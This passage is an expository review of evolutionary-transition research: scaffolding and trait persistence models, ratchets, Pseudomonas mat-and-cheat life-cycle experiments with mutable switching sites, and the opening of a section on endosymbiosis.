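The experiment shows that selection among communities can outweigh a growth advantage among cells. It doesn't show that the communities became better at producing yellow offspring, because the experimenters removed the least yellow half in every cycle, and stochastic correction is enough to explain the result. Rainey predicts that this ability would improve. Suppose only one in ten offspring closely resembles its parent, and a mutant red cell interacts with green cells in a way that raises this to half. Its community would then leave five times as many close copies and soon replace the others. The interaction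 might be physical attachment, or chemicals that affect the other strain's growth. Experimenters could test the prediction by no longer choosing by color, as in the simulations, and seeing whether the communities stay yellow. They could also start wells with lopsided mixtures and see whether these return to an even one.

### Breeding other microbial communities

Biologists have tried to breed microbial communities for useful functions since at least 2000, when Swenson and colleagues selected soil communities for their effect on plant growth and for breaking down a pollutant. Doulcier and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that selection on communities works. Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024) are more skeptical of them in *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, noting that some control lines also improved and that overall the communities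 did not differ significantly from those at the start.

Later attempts have had mixed results. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, a meta-analysis, found that responses varied greatly between experiments and that the average effect was not significantly different from zero. Selection worked better when nothing migrated between communities and when experimenters had more communities to choose from, both of which fit the models.

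*Selection and transmission of the gut microbiome alone can shift mammalian behavior* compared gut microbes that experimenters had passed from mouse to mouse, with selection in some lines and without it in control lines. The selected and control lines differed in composition only in the later rounds, and the number of transfers had a stronger effect than selection did. Repeated transfer alone can change a community greatly, so these experiments need control lines that go through the same transfers.

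Arias-Sánchez and colleagues avoided the problem of inheritance by assembling each new set of communities themselves. They started with 29 communities, each with four of 11 bacterial species, and let them grow for four days on an industrial pollutant. They then separated the species in the ten best communities and used them to assemble 29 new ones, again with equal amounts of each species. In 21 of these they swapped one species for another.

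After 18 rounds, the five best communities broke down 73% of the pollutant on average, compared with 62% for the five best at the start and 63% in a line where communities were chosen at random. The method worked, but a pair of species that the experimenters tested separately did at least as well as the best community. Most species had barely changed from their ancestors, so the improvement came mainly from finding better combinations. The two lines together tried 167 of the 174 combinations the method allowed. Offspring communities resembled their parents because the experimenters recorded which species were in each parent and put those species together again.

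## How a trait outlasts the structure that produced it

The simulated red and blue collectives stayed purple after selection for that color ended, but not indefinitely. In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Guilhem Doulcier, Peter Takacs and two colleagues distinguish three degrees of persistence. Some traits disappear within a few generations because variants already in the population replace them. Others, like the purple color, last until new mutations undermine them. The most durable traits are evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare mutants with slightly different values can't displace them.

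Doulcier's team counts a trait as endogenized if it is evolutionarily stable once the surroundings have returned to their earlier state. This definition concerns only the trait, so a population could meet it even if the surroundings still separated the groups, timed their dispersal and supplied their food.

### Sticky cells on a grid

Slow growth in Black and colleagues' model would not survive the loss of the patches. Bourrat proposed that a gene with several effects might protect it. In his model, slow-growing cells are also sticky. They tend to stay in their patch and make it hard for other cells to move in. For example, the gene could make cells produce a glue that holds them in place, and producing the glue could slow their growth.

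The cells live on a grid of 200 patches. Each cell has a heritable growth rate between 0 and 2, which a mutation can raise or lower by 1% of the maximum. The rules are:

1. A patch can feed only a limited number of cells, S. If a group outgrows the limit, all its cells die and the patch refills. The food also spoils after 30 cell generations, with the same result.
2. After dividing, a cell may move to a neighboring patch. Fast growers are more likely to move, and sticky residents usually keep newcomers out.
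3. Every T cell generations, conditions change and ordinary division stops for one generation. Each patch can then send one cell, a propagule, to a neighboring patch. Only cells with a growth rate below 0.5 can become propagules.

The scaffold blocks the movement in rule 2, so cells can leave a patch only as propagules. Bourrat ran the model without the scaffold, with it, and with it for only the first 1,500 of 30,000 cell generations. He tried values of T from 3 to 10 and of S from 4 to 20.

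Growth rates started at about 1 on average, so only about five of the 200 founding cells were slow enough to become propagules. Without the scaffold, growth rates always rose to nearly 2, because fast cells could escape to other patches before exhausting their own. With the scaffold, growth rates usually fell below 0.3. The population died out when T was above 8 and S was below 10, because groups used up their food before they could send out a propagule.

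After Bourrat lifted the scaffold, growth rose a little but stayed below 0.5 for the rest of the run if neither T nor S was too large. Otherwise it climbed back toward 2. With S at 12 and T at 10, for example, growth returned to its maximum. With T at 9 it was also rising, but so slowly that it would have needed more than 30,000 generations to reach it.

The threshold of 0.5 explains why growth could stay low. A cell just above it moves between patches slightly more often than a cell just below it, but can no longer become a propagule. If chances to send out propagules come often, the loss outweighs the gain. A longer interval makes those chances rarer, and a higher limit on group size makes fast growth less dangerous, so either change can favor crossing the threshold. A very fast cell would do better than the slow ones even when T and S are small, but getting from 0.5 to 2 takes at least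 75 mutations, and the first ones are harmful.

The result therefore depends on mutations being small. Bourrat acknowledges that a single mutation to fast growth would break up the groups. He suggests that to withstand it, the groups would need either policing, meaning mechanisms that eliminate deviant cells, or cells that change their surroundings in a way that favors slow growers.

The slow climb at T = 9 is another reason for doubt, because a simulation of fixed length can't always distinguish a permanent trait from one that is disappearing slowly. Bourrat calls his analysis preliminary and recommends checking it with analytical methods, which he and Doulcier's team later used on a simpler model.

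### A trait that follows its surroundings

In the model by Doulcier's team, a patch holds R units of food, and a single particle founds each group. Each time a particle uses up a unit of food, it either divides, with probability p, or leaves as a propagule. If the propagule reaches an empty patch, it founds a new group there. Otherwise it dies. When the food runs out, any particles still in the patch die and the patch refills.

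Once the population has settled, each group founds one new group on average. A mutant will spread if its groups send out more propagules than the others do. If p is 0, the founder leaves without dividing, so the group sends out exactly one propagule. If p is 1, no particle leaves, and the group dies when its food runs out. The best value of p, calculated from the model's rules, is about 0.70 with 100 units of food and 0.66 with 20. It is lower with less food because the group has less time to benefit from building up its numbers.

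If the patches shrink from 100 units to 20 and later return to 100, the population's p will fall from 0.70 to 0.66 and then return to 0.70, however long the patches stayed small. This happens because each patch size has a single best value of p, and selection moves the population toward it from either side.

### Two stable states and a valley between them

The result changes if particles can respond to whether they are alone. In a second version of the model, the trait θ (theta) is both the probability that a lone particle divides and the probability that a particle that is not alone leaves. At θ = 0.5, being alone makes no difference. At θ = 1, a lone particle always divides and a particle that is not alone always leaves. The group then alternates between one particle and two, and every second unit of food produces a propagule, which is the most any group can achieve.

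The rules give these average numbers of propagules per group:

| θ | Patches with 100 units | Patches with 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.66 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 |

In the large patches, the numbers fall and then rise. At 0.41, most founders leave at once, but about one group in six grows to more than 20 particles and sends out about 40 propagules before the food runs out. At 0.66, the group stays small and keeps shrinking back to a single particle, which then leaves about a third of the time. On average, the group has used only nine of its 100 units of food when the last particle leaves. At 1, a lone particle never leaves, so no food is wasted.

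In the small patches, food runs out before a group at 0.41 can grow large enough to send out many propagules, so every increase in θ is an improvement.

Doulcier's team started with patches of 100 units and particles at θ = 0.5, and θ soon fell to about 0.41. Groups at θ = 1 would have sent out nearly six times as many propagules, but selection couldn't move the population there. Each small increase in θ from 0.41 reduced the number of propagules until θ passed 0.66, a dip that biologists call a fitness valley.

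Then the team shrank the patches to 20 units, and θ began to rise. If θ was well past 0.66 when they restored the patches to 100 units, it continued to 1 and stayed there. If they restored the patches too early, it fell back to 0.41. When they kept the patches small for an intermediate period, some runs succeeded and others failed, because useful mutations arise at unpredictable times.

Three conditions are necessary for this kind of persistence:

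1. Without the scaffold, both the uncoordinated and the coordinated state are evolutionarily stable.
2. Under the scaffold, the uncoordinated state is unstable.
3. The scaffold lasts long enough for the population to get past the lowest point of the valley.

The first version of the model fails the first condition because it has only one stable value for each patch size. The second version meets all three conditions and shows hysteresis, meaning it stays changed after the cause of the change has reversed. The patches end at the same size they started, but θ goes from 0.41 to 1.

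Bourrat and colleagues illustrate the conditions in *Individuality Through Ecology* with a patch that contains two kinds of food. Any cell can use the first kind alone. The second supports faster growth, but only cells that coordinate can use it, and switching to it lowers fitness at first. Cells that live on the first food therefore don't switch. If a change in the environment removes the first food's advantage for a while, the cells must either evolve coordination or die out. Once they coordinate, they keep using the second food even after the old environment returns, because they grow faster on it.

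Two states that each last for a time are not enough to meet the first condition. In simulations by Jones and colleagues, a single unstructured population of microbes switched back and forth between all helpful and all selfish. A change from helpful to selfish was about 2,400 times as likely as the reverse when food was plentiful, and still about twice as likely when food was very scarce. A selfish mutant could always take over a helpful population. Jones and colleagues conclude that helpfulness can persist only if the cells change or the surroundings continue to support them.

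The conditions also aren't specific to groups. Doulcier's team notes that the same reasoning may apply to traits unrelated to transitions in individuality. Finding hysteresis is therefore not enough to show that a new level of individual has appeared, though it can explain why a trait persists.

### Goldilocks zones

The patches in the last example changed over time, but small and large patches can also exist side by side. Doulcier's team simulated 980 patches along a gradient from 100 units of food down to 2. Propagules could reach only patches of the same size or one size larger or smaller. At the start, particles with θ = 0.5 occupied only the richest patches.

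They soon spread down the gradient, although the poorest patches were usually empty because groups there were too small to last. θ then fell toward 0.41 in patches with more than about 39 units and rose to 1 in smaller ones, because the valley exists only above that size. Finally, the coordinated particles spread back up the gradient and displaced the uncoordinated ones, even in the richest patches. Coordination could not have evolved there, but once it arrived, coordinated groups produced 50 propagules each, compared with 8.6 for uncoordinated groups.

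Coordination can evolve only in patches between the poorest that can support a population and those with 39 units, a range the team calls a "Goldilocks zone". This zone can be a small part of the area where coordinated groups eventually live, so even rare scaffolds could have started transitions whose results are now widespread. The team mentions a possible example, the hypothesis that the first cells formed in mineral pores at hydrothermal vents, which cover very little of the ocean floor. This is only an analogy, since the model includes no chemistry.

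To succeed outside the zone, coordinated groups must either outcompete their ancestors or settle where their ancestors could not live. Their advantage in the simulation is unusually large, partly because the particles detect one another perfectly and respond without delay. Real groups might evolve coordination in a Goldilocks zone but never spread beyond it.

Goldilocks zones also make the scaffolding hypothesis harder to test. Bourrat and colleagues say that real scaffolds are inherently difficult to find because they disappear once groups no longer need them. If groups also spread away from the place where they evolved, a biologist who studied them later might find no trace of a scaffold. But there would also be no trace if a scaffold had never existed, so finding none doesn't favor the hypothesis over its rivals. Experiments that impose a scaffold and then remove it are more informative.

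### Ratchets

In the models so far, the valley depends on the rules and the patch size. Mutations that accumulate while cells live in groups can also make it harder to return to single-celled life. Libby, Conlin and colleagues studied this possibility in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (2016) because simple groups are as easy to lose as they are to evolve. They cite experiments in which yeast clusters were about 10% less fit than single cells when nothing selected for fast settling, and mat-forming *Pseudomonas* had a fitness disadvantage of about 20% when it didn't need to reach the surface. Single-celled mutants should therefore take over if conditions stop favoring groups.

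Libby and colleagues modeled cells that can switch between living in groups and living alone, in environments that favor one or the other. They call a mutation a type 1 ratchet if it helps cells in groups but harms cells that live alone.

Suppose conditions once favored groups but now favor single cells, which have a fitness of 1, while group cells have 0.9. Under the earlier conditions, a mutation arose that raised a group cell's fitness by 0.03. In the model, a fifth of this benefit, 0.006, carries over to the new conditions, while any descendant that goes back to living alone loses 0.03. The mutation therefore reduces the advantage of going back from 0.1 to 0.064. After three such mutations, group cells have a fitness of 0.918 and cells that return to living alone have 0.91, so going back is no longer an advantage.

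In the simulations, the longer a population had lived in conditions that favored groups, the longer single cells took to become 99% of it after conditions changed. When single cells started with an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the ratchet made no difference in the time available, because a larger initial gap is harder to close.

In an extreme version of the model, cells no longer gained any advantage by reverting to living alone, and in some runs group cells were still present when the simulation ended after 300 rounds of growth. Bourrat writes that cells in this model ultimately revert, but this claim overlooks these runs. Libby and colleagues think the extreme case may be common in complex organisms, whose cells often can't survive on their own.

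A type 2 ratchet makes the switch back to single-celled life rarer. Where groups do better, a lineage that keeps producing single cells grows more slowly than one that doesn't, so the switching rate in the simulations evolved from 0.1 to about 0.001.

Each type of ratchet can promote the other. If conditions alternate every ten generations and each way of life has an advantage of 0.1 in its own conditions, the best switching rate is about 0.2. If type 1 mutations reduce the single cells' advantage to 0.07, the best rate falls below one in a million. Less switching in turn gives further type 1 mutations more opportunities to arise, because more cells reproduce in groups.

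Bourrat and colleagues treat ratchets as a special case of tradeoff breaking, because these rare mutations change which combinations of traits are possible.

There is little evidence for type 1 ratchets in real organisms. Snowflake yeast repeatedly evolved higher rates of cell death, which may help clusters by limiting their size and is presumably bad for a cell on its own. Libby and colleagues say that experimenters should test such traits by having cells with the trait compete against cells without it, both in groups and alone.

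A ratchet can also interfere with reproduction. The slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms a many-celled body when food runs out, but it colonizes new places as spores that hatch into single amoebas. A mutation that prevented its cells from living alone would stop it from founding new groups. The same problem arises for any collective whose offspring begin as free-living cells, because they must survive alone until a new group forms.

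Libby and colleagues assigned a fitness to cells in groups and tracked the number of those cells, but did not model the groups themselves or their reproduction. So ratchets can explain why cells stay in groups, but not how one group produces another.

### Which functions have moved inside

Bourrat's model and the second version of the model by Doulcier's team do include new groups. In both, however, the surroundings continue to do part of the work after the supposed removal of the scaffold:

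| Function | Bourrat's model, after removal | Doulcier's team, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping groups apart | Patches and the cells' stickiness | Patches, which admit newcomers only when empty |
| Sending out founders | Slow cells, by an assumed rule | Any particle, by an assumed rule |
| Timing their departure | A periodic change in the surroundings | The particles' response to company |
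| Supplying new sites and food | Patches that refill | Patches that refill |

Each model makes one externally imposed function at least partly internal. In Bourrat's model, stickiness partly replaces the ban on movement. In the other, the particles evolve a response that controls when founders leave, which wind or tide controlled in Black and colleagues' model.

But neither model shows group reproduction evolving from nothing. Bourrat compares the propagule to a germ cell, the kind of cell from which an animal's offspring develop. In his model, though, any cell with a growth rate below 0.5 can automatically found a group, and the surroundings provide the opportunity every T generations. Selection makes such cells common but doesn't create their ability to found groups. In the model by Doulcier's team, every particle with a θ between 0 and 1 can already leave and found a group at the start.

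Both models also keep part of the scaffold. Bourrat lifts the ban on movement but keeps the patches and the periodic event. Doulcier's team says that it changes the size of the patches but does not remove them. Without patches, coordinated particles would still respond to the presence of other particles, but nothing would divide them into groups.

Group size is another limitation. A perfectly coordinated group never has more than two particles, whereas uncoordinated groups in large patches can grow to more than 20, so the trait that persists makes groups smaller. This is partly because no particle dies before the food runs out, so a larger group is no safer from extinction. With less perfect coordination, in an extension of the model, groups reached a maximum of about four particles on average, but the hysteresis tended to disappear as groups became larger. The model thus offers little support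 for this route to bodies with many cells. Doulcier's team adds that both scaffolding and persistence might become harder if propagules could enter occupied patches.

A collective need not withstand every possible change to count as an individual. Bourrat points out that cells in an animal's body can return to multiplying for themselves, as some biologists think happens in cancer, yet few people would deny that an animal is an individual. A biologist can still ask whether the collective or its surroundings perform each function.

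If a trait disappears after experimenters restore the original conditions, Doulcier's team suggests that the scaffold may not have lasted long enough or that there may have been no valley to cross. Experimenters can test the first explanation by keeping the scaffold in place for longer, and the second by trying many other conditions and looking for abrupt changes in how the population evolves. If the trait persists, they still need to test whether reproduction has become internal. They would have to stop providing separate patches and stop moving founders between them, then see whether the groups still produce new groups.

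## Bacteria kept on an imposed life cycle

The experiments closest to the pond of reeds use bacteria in glass vials. For more than a decade, Rainey and his colleagues have made lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternate between forming a mat and living as separate cells, replacing lineages that fail with copies of those that succeed. The bacteria have evolved faster and more reliable ways of changing form, but the researchers still move them from vial to vial.

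### Mats and cheats

An unshaken vial of broth works much like the pond. The ancestral bacteria use up most of the oxygen, and mutants that overproduce cellulose, which acts as a glue, form a mat at the surface. Biologists can easily tell the two types apart on an agar plate, where mat-forming cells grow into wrinkled colonies and ancestral cells grow into smooth ones.

Making glue takes energy. A mutant that stops making it saves that energy but still gets oxygen as part of the mat, so these mutants, which biologists call cheats, spread until the mat weakens and sinks. In 2010, Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed that cheats could also be how a mat reproduces. A cheat can swim away and multiply, and some of its descendants may mutate back into mat-formers. Cheats would then resemble germ cells, such as eggs and sperm, and the mat the body that produces them.

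Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, turned this proposal into an experiment. Each generation of the life cycle has four steps:

1. The experimenters put cells from one wrinkled colony into a fresh vial. The bacteria have six days to form a mat, keep it intact and produce some smooth cells.
2. The experimenters check the mat, shake the vial and spread a diluted sample on agar. They pool all the smooth colonies that grow and put a drop of the mixture into another fresh vial.
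3. The bacteria have three days to produce mat-formers again.
4. The experimenters spread a second sample on agar and pick one colony of the most common wrinkled type, which founds the next generation.

A lineage dies out if its mat collapses or if the required type of colony doesn't appear on the plate. The bacteria therefore have to grow, hold the mat together and mutate at the right times. The experimenters separate the two types of cell, carry them to new vials and provide the food.

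In a first attempt, the team started 120 lineages and did not replace any that failed. All died out by the sixth generation, mostly because they did not produce enough smooth cells by day six.

The team then divided 120 new lineages into 15 populations of eight. When a lineage failed, a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population replaced it. About five of the eight lineages in each population failed every generation. At that rate, only about one of the 120 lineages would be left after five generations without replacement. With replacement, every population still had living lineages after ten generations, and lineages that were better at completing the cycle had more chances to spread.

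### Passing cheats on or removing them

Hammerschmidt's team ran a second set of 120 lineages as a control. The vials, bottlenecks and replacements were the same, but the experimenters picked wrinkled colonies at both transfers, so cheats never founded a new population. This life cycle resembles that of a mat that reproduces by breaking into pieces.

After ten generations, the team compared evolved lineages with ancestral mat-formers:

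| Measure | Cheats passed on | Cheats removed |
|---|---|---|
| New mats left after a full cycle | More | More |
| Cells in a mat after six days | Fewer | More |
| Production of smooth cells | Earlier and more reliable | Later and less common |

Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpreted the first column as fitness decoupling, and so as a sign that selection had begun to shift from cells to groups. The proof by Bourrat and colleagues undermines this interpretation, because the number of cells on day six and the number of mats after a full cycle cover different periods. Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey also coauthored the later paper that contains this proof.

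The change in smooth-cell production is more informative. When the team left mats alone for twelve days, the evolved lineages were most likely to contain smooth cells on day six, the day the experimenters had always made the transfer. Smooth cells did not grow any faster than before, so the mats probably produced them at a higher rate. The evidence that evolved lineages left more mats is weaker, because the difference between the 14 evolved types and 15 ancestral ones was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039).

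The control shows that bottlenecks and the replacement of failed lineages are not enough to make switching evolve. Lineages in the control never needed to switch, but those in the main experiment died if they didn't, so the experiment shows that selection among lineages can improve switching when survival depends on it. It doesn't show whether cheats would found new mats if nobody picked them out and moved them to a fresh vial.

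### A switch made of repeated letters

The most successful lineage, line 17, had evolved a genetic switch. A cell makes glue only when it contains plenty of a signaling molecule called cyclic-di-GMP. One of the enzymes that make this molecule is encoded by a gene called *wspR*, which contains a run of seven Gs (G is one of the four letters of DNA).

Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so an eighth G makes the cell misread everything after it. The enzyme stops working, and the cell stops making glue and becomes smooth. If a descendant loses the extra G, it can form mats again.

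Such errors are normally rare, because cells correct most copying mistakes. In line 17, a mutation in *mutS*, a gene for part of the correcting machinery, made errors more frequent, especially in runs of Gs. When Hammerschmidt and colleagues repaired *mutS*, the lineage switched more slowly and less reliably.

The switch arose in one lineage, whose descendants replaced the others until they filled all eight places in the population. The switch also depended on that lineage's earlier mutations. Some had kept the pathway containing *wspR* permanently active, and others had used up alternative genetic routes to making mats. The same *mutS* mutation might therefore have had much less effect in the ancestor.

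The switch had drawbacks too. If each change of form took one mutation, a mat-former from generation 11 would differ from the original smooth ancestor by 21 mutations, but the one the team sequenced had 53.

Hammerschmidt's team described the switching as a developmental program. Summers's doctoral thesis at the University of Kiel, *Evolution of developmental regulation in a simple multicellular life cycle* (2023), calls it "a far cry from a developmentally regulated life cycle". Summers is right about the mechanism. In an animal, cells with the same genes become skin or muscle in response to signals. In line 17, copying errors produce cells of the other type at random, and conditions in the vial then determine whether those cells multiply.

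### When lineages mix

In these experiments, smooth cells from a vial always founded the next vial of the same lineage. In 2020, Rose and colleagues tested what happens when smooth cells from different lineages mix. According to Summers, selection then favored faster growth of individual cells over completion of the life cycle, and better lineages and smaller mats did not appear together.

This fits the argument about pooled founders in the patch model. If smooth cells from eight lineages share a vial for three days, the fastest growers will leave the most descendants, including in vials that their own lineage did nothing to gain. A lineage that is good at switching then no longer gets all the benefit. The glass walls and separate transfers are therefore essential to the scaffold.

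### The switch over ten more generations

In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025), Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues tested whether the switch remained useful. They kept line 17 on the life cycle for ten more generations, along with a version whose switch they had disabled by repairing *mutS*. Each version started in 48 standard vials (17 mm wide) and 48 large ones (35 mm wide). A wide mat is harder to hold together. In the first generation, 40 of 96 mats collapsed in the large vials, compared with 3 of 96 in the standard ones.

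Lineages with the switch died out less often in vials of both sizes. In the large vials they also evolved sturdier mats, and collapses became rarer from the fifth generation on.

Lineages without the switch often failed in the standard vials and did not improve overall, but some still spread. In one group of eight, only one lineage survived the fifth generation, so its descendants filled all eight places in the next, and 11 of its descendants were alive at the end. Doulcier and colleagues found no convincing evidence that these descendants completed the cycle any better than their ancestor. Because the experimenters fill every vacancy, a lineage can spread through luck alone, so its spread is weak evidence of adaptation.

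In the large vials, nearly all the lineages without the switch died. Every lineage alive at the end descended from one that had gained a mutation in *mutL*, another gene for correcting copying errors, in the second generation. Without this mutation, all would have been extinct by the third generation. When the team reversed it, most of the benefit disappeared. The mutation mainly helped smooth cells give rise to mat-formers. Selection had again produced switching through a high mutation rate, this time using a different gene.

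In the standard vials, however, lineages with the switch began to do worse after the third generation. Their mats collapsed more often, and they changed form less reliably. Doulcier and colleagues think this happened because so few lineages were dying. With few dead lineages to replace, selection among lineages was weak, while selection among the cells in each vial continued. As with the purple color in the simulated droplets, the ability to complete the cycle seems to have declined once selection for it weakened.

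### A site that mutates ten thousand times faster

A high mutation rate throughout the genome is a crude way to switch, because it damages many other genes. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes a lineage whose mutation rate rose almost entirely in one place in the genome.

The experimenters started four populations of eight lineages each from mat-formers that carried an average of about nine mutations from an earlier experiment. The bacteria had six days to produce smooth cells and three to produce mat-formers again. They used a single colony at every transfer and replaced failed lineages with randomly chosen survivors. Two populations evolved mutation rates 300 and 350 times higher throughout the genome. A third died out after 48 changes of form. The fourth lasted for 80 changes, until the experiment ended, and its general mutation rate had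 not changed.

The team identified 548 mutations in this fourth population's history. Early on, lineages changed form through mutations in many genes. Later, most of the mutations affected one gene that normally reduces cyclic-di-GMP and so keeps cells smooth. This gene was involved in 306 of the 520 transitions that the team traced, and 186 of those 306 came from gaining or losing copies of a seven-letter sequence, GGTGCCC.

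The original gene contains this sequence once. A second copy adds seven letters, which is not a multiple of three, so the rest of the gene is misread and the cell forms mats. Losing the extra copy restores the gene. Gaining two more also restores it, because three extra copies add 21 letters, which is a multiple of three.

Repeats also make further errors more likely, because the two strands of DNA can separate during copying and rejoin one repeat out of place. One extra copy raised the rate of such errors in the gene about 150-fold, and with five extra copies the rate was more than 10,000 times the ancestor's. The rest of the genome did not mutate noticeably faster.

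As these mutations became common, the proportion of lineages that died at each transition fell from 26% to 10%. If each transition carries the same risk, a lineage's chance of surviving ten in a row rises from about 5% to about 35%.

Natural selection can't favor a mutation for being useful later, so the origin of the site needs explaining. Before the repeats took over, this gene and the DNA next to it had collected 24 mutations, each of which made a cell change form. Some damaged the gene's product, so the cell formed mats. Others compensated for the damage by making the cell use the gene more, so it became smooth again. By the end, cells used the gene about 30 times as much as the ancestor did, and heavily used genes mutate more easily.

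Every step was therefore useful to the cell it happened in. Different lineages changed form through different mutations, and some of these mutations made a lineage better able to change form again. Selection among lineages kept the lineages with those mutations and eliminated the others.

Barnett and colleagues then made the regime harsher by reducing the populations 30-fold and giving the bacteria only 24 hours for each change of form. They started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy. Most lineages became smooth by losing that copy, and all of these died at the next transition because they could not switch back in time. The lineages that lasted had gained copies instead. After ten transitions, they had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16, so the site could evolve to match how often conditions changed.

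Fast switching also gave cells more time to acquire and spread other useful mutations before the transfer. When mutations in the repeats turned mat-formers into smooth cells, 21% of the cells carried an additional mutation, compared with 6% when other mutations caused the switch. In one lineage, two additional mutations together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40%.

Barnett's team calls the regime contrived. Without replacement, all four populations would have died out early. But disease-causing bacteria have similar mutable sites, which help them escape the immune system by changing their surfaces. An infection could impose several parts of the regime, because the immune system kills lineages that don't change and only a few cells reach the next host. It is therefore plausible that such sites evolve in nature. However, they help lineages of single cells survive, and are not evidence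 that groups of cells have begun to reproduce.

### Switching without mutation

The agar plates made it unlikely that the original regime could produce switching by gene regulation. The experimenters judged how cells lived in the vial by whether their colonies on the plates were wrinkled or smooth. A cell that made glue at the surface of the broth but not on agar would form a smooth colony, and its lineage would be counted as a failure.

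This happened to a descendant of line 17 with repaired *mutS*. After further generations on the life cycle, one strain grew into smooth colonies at 28 °C and wrinkled ones at 20 °C. It kept this response when the experimenters repeatedly regrew it from single colonies, so it was changing form without mutation. It could also form a weak mat in broth. But the plates were always at 28 °C, where it looked smooth, and the lineage went extinct in the next generation. Later, Summers found that three single-letter mutations were enough to produce the temperature response.

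Summers therefore designed a regime that tests what the cells do:

1. A single swimming cell founds a vial. After four days, the experimenter picks up to 12 colonies at random, whatever they look like, and puts each into a small well of broth. At least one must form a mat.
2. That mat-former founds a new vial and has six days to build a lasting mat and produce cells that swim.
3. The experimenter stabs a sample into very soft agar. After 30 hours, the cells must have spread across at least 10 to 15 mm. A cell from the outer edge founds the next generation.

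In tests, the ancestral type spread across about 22 mm, a typical mat-former across 7 mm, and mutants without working flagella (the filaments bacteria swim with) across less than 1 mm.

In a trial with 32 lineages, some still changed by mutation, some regulated their genes in response to their surroundings, and some were generalists that could pass both tests without a new mutation. Summers then ran 192 lineages for five generations. Extinctions became rarer, mats and swimming improved, and several lineages evolved different ways to regulate the change. Some of them became better at completing the cycle without their cells becoming less competitive, which Summers calls tradeoff breaking.

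Regulation resembles development in animals and plants more closely than a mutable site does. Its rapid evolution is less surprising because the ancestor already forms a thin, weak mat in unshaken broth without a mutation, and already has dozens of enzymes that can adjust cyclic-di-GMP. According to Summers, the evolved lineages mostly changed the threshold at which existing pathways respond. This is another case of co-option, this time combined with a scaffold, since the regime created selection for a coordinated life cycle and the cells already had most of the mechanisms for one.

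*Bacterial collectives* (Rodríguez Sánchez, 2026), a second Kiel thesis, followed two lineages with regulated life cycles over a longer period. The lineages carried different earlier mutations, so one completed the cycle more reliably than the other. Members of a less reliable lineage die more often and leave more vacancies, so the bacteria's own genes partly determine how strong selection among lineages will be.

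In another experiment, Rodríguez Sánchez varied how often lineages died and why. More deaths sped up adaptation, and only populations with lineage deaths reached higher fitness. Still, the need to persist was enough to refine some traits of the life cycle. This seems at odds with the decline that Doulcier's team saw when deaths became rare. One possible reason for the difference is that the team's bacteria had a high mutation rate, which would degrade useful traits faster.

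*Context-Dependent Adaptation in Structured Environments* (2026), which Rodríguez Sánchez worked on with Yuya Karita, analyzes how mat formation depends on cell density. If density matters, the number of cells an experimenter transfers may affect whether a mat forms, even when the cells have the right mutation. A strain that forms mats reliably in the laboratory might do so less reliably if single cells had to found mats in open water.

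### What the bacteria do now

The experiments moved some functions into the bacteria and left others with the experimenters:

| Function | At the start | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the next type of cell | Rare mutations in many genes | A mutable site, or gene regulation |
| Having those cells ready on time | Often fails | Much more reliable |
| Keeping a large mat intact | Often fails | More reliable |
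| Choosing which cells found the next vial | Experimenters | Experimenters, with help from swimming in Summers's regime |
| Moving founders to a new vial | Experimenters | Experimenters |
| Keeping lineages apart | Glass walls and separate transfers | The same |
| Supplying fresh food | Experimenters | Experimenters |
| Replacing failed lineages | Experimenters | Experimenters |

The evolved lineages were likely to have smooth cells on day six, when the transfer took place. Their timing had evolved to fit the experimenters' schedule, but the experimenters still set the day of transfer.

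The evolved switching is still more than a persisting trait such as slow growth, because it produces the cells from which new mats arise and is therefore part of a mechanism of group reproduction. In the models of grids and patches, an assumed rule allowed any suitable cell to leave and found a group, whereas the bacteria had to evolve a working mechanism from real genes. They have internalized the production of propagules, but not their delivery to a place where a separate mat can grow.

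### Stopping the transfers

None of these *Pseudomonas* experiments removed the regime and tested whether mats still produced mats. In 2026, Rodríguez Sánchez still described the mats as lacking "intrinsic group-level reproduction". The decline of line 17 in standard vials comes closest to such a test, but only selection among lineages had weakened in that case, and the experimenters still sorted the cells and moved them to fresh vials.

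Chavhan, Dey and Lind (2023) ran a more direct test in other bacteria, described in *Bacteria evolve macroscopic multicellularity by the genetic assimilation of phenotypically plastic cell clustering*. They selected for large clusters of cells. In each round they shook a cluster apart and moved a small piece into fresh broth, where it grew into a new cluster. Afterward they put an evolved strain into an arena where it could reach fresh food without anyone transferring it, and old clusters produced new ones on their own. A second strain did the same in a different arena, at both its usual salinity and a high one.

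This shows that some evolved groups can form new clusters without the pipette. The arena still provided fresh food and room to spread, as any environment must. But two strains are a small sample, and forming a new cluster is only the first requirement for becoming a unit of selection. Experimenters would also need to show that the clusters meet Lewontin's three conditions when nobody chooses among them.

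A similar test with *Pseudomonas* could use a shallow tray of broth with several upright rods, one of which already has a mat. The ancestral bacteria also swim and mutate into mat-formers, so new mats on the other rods would not be enough evidence. Experimenters would have to mark the cells of the first mat, trace the new mats back to it, and compare line 17 and Summers's regulated strains with the ancestor. If the evolved strains spread from rod to rod more reliably, and the new mats inherited their parents' traits, the bacteria would have taken over the delivery of propagules as well, though the rods would still keep the mats apart.

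## Endosymbiosis: how two reproducing lineages become one

The mats in Rainey's vials depended on experimenters to carry their founders to fresh broth. A host cell can do the carrying for bacteria that live inside it. When it divides, some of the bacteria may end up in each daughter cell, where they have food and room to multiply.

Biologists call such a partnership endosymbiosis and the inner partner the symbiont. A few symbionts have become organelles, specialized parts of a cell. The best known are mitochondria and the plastids that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae. According to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024), both descend from bacteria that entered other cells more than 1.5 billion years ago.

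Host and symbiont can both reproduce at the start. By the end, the host cell reproduces with its organelles inside, and the organelles can't multiply anywhere else. The host is thus a scaffold for the symbiont, and the symbiont usually comes to need it more and more:

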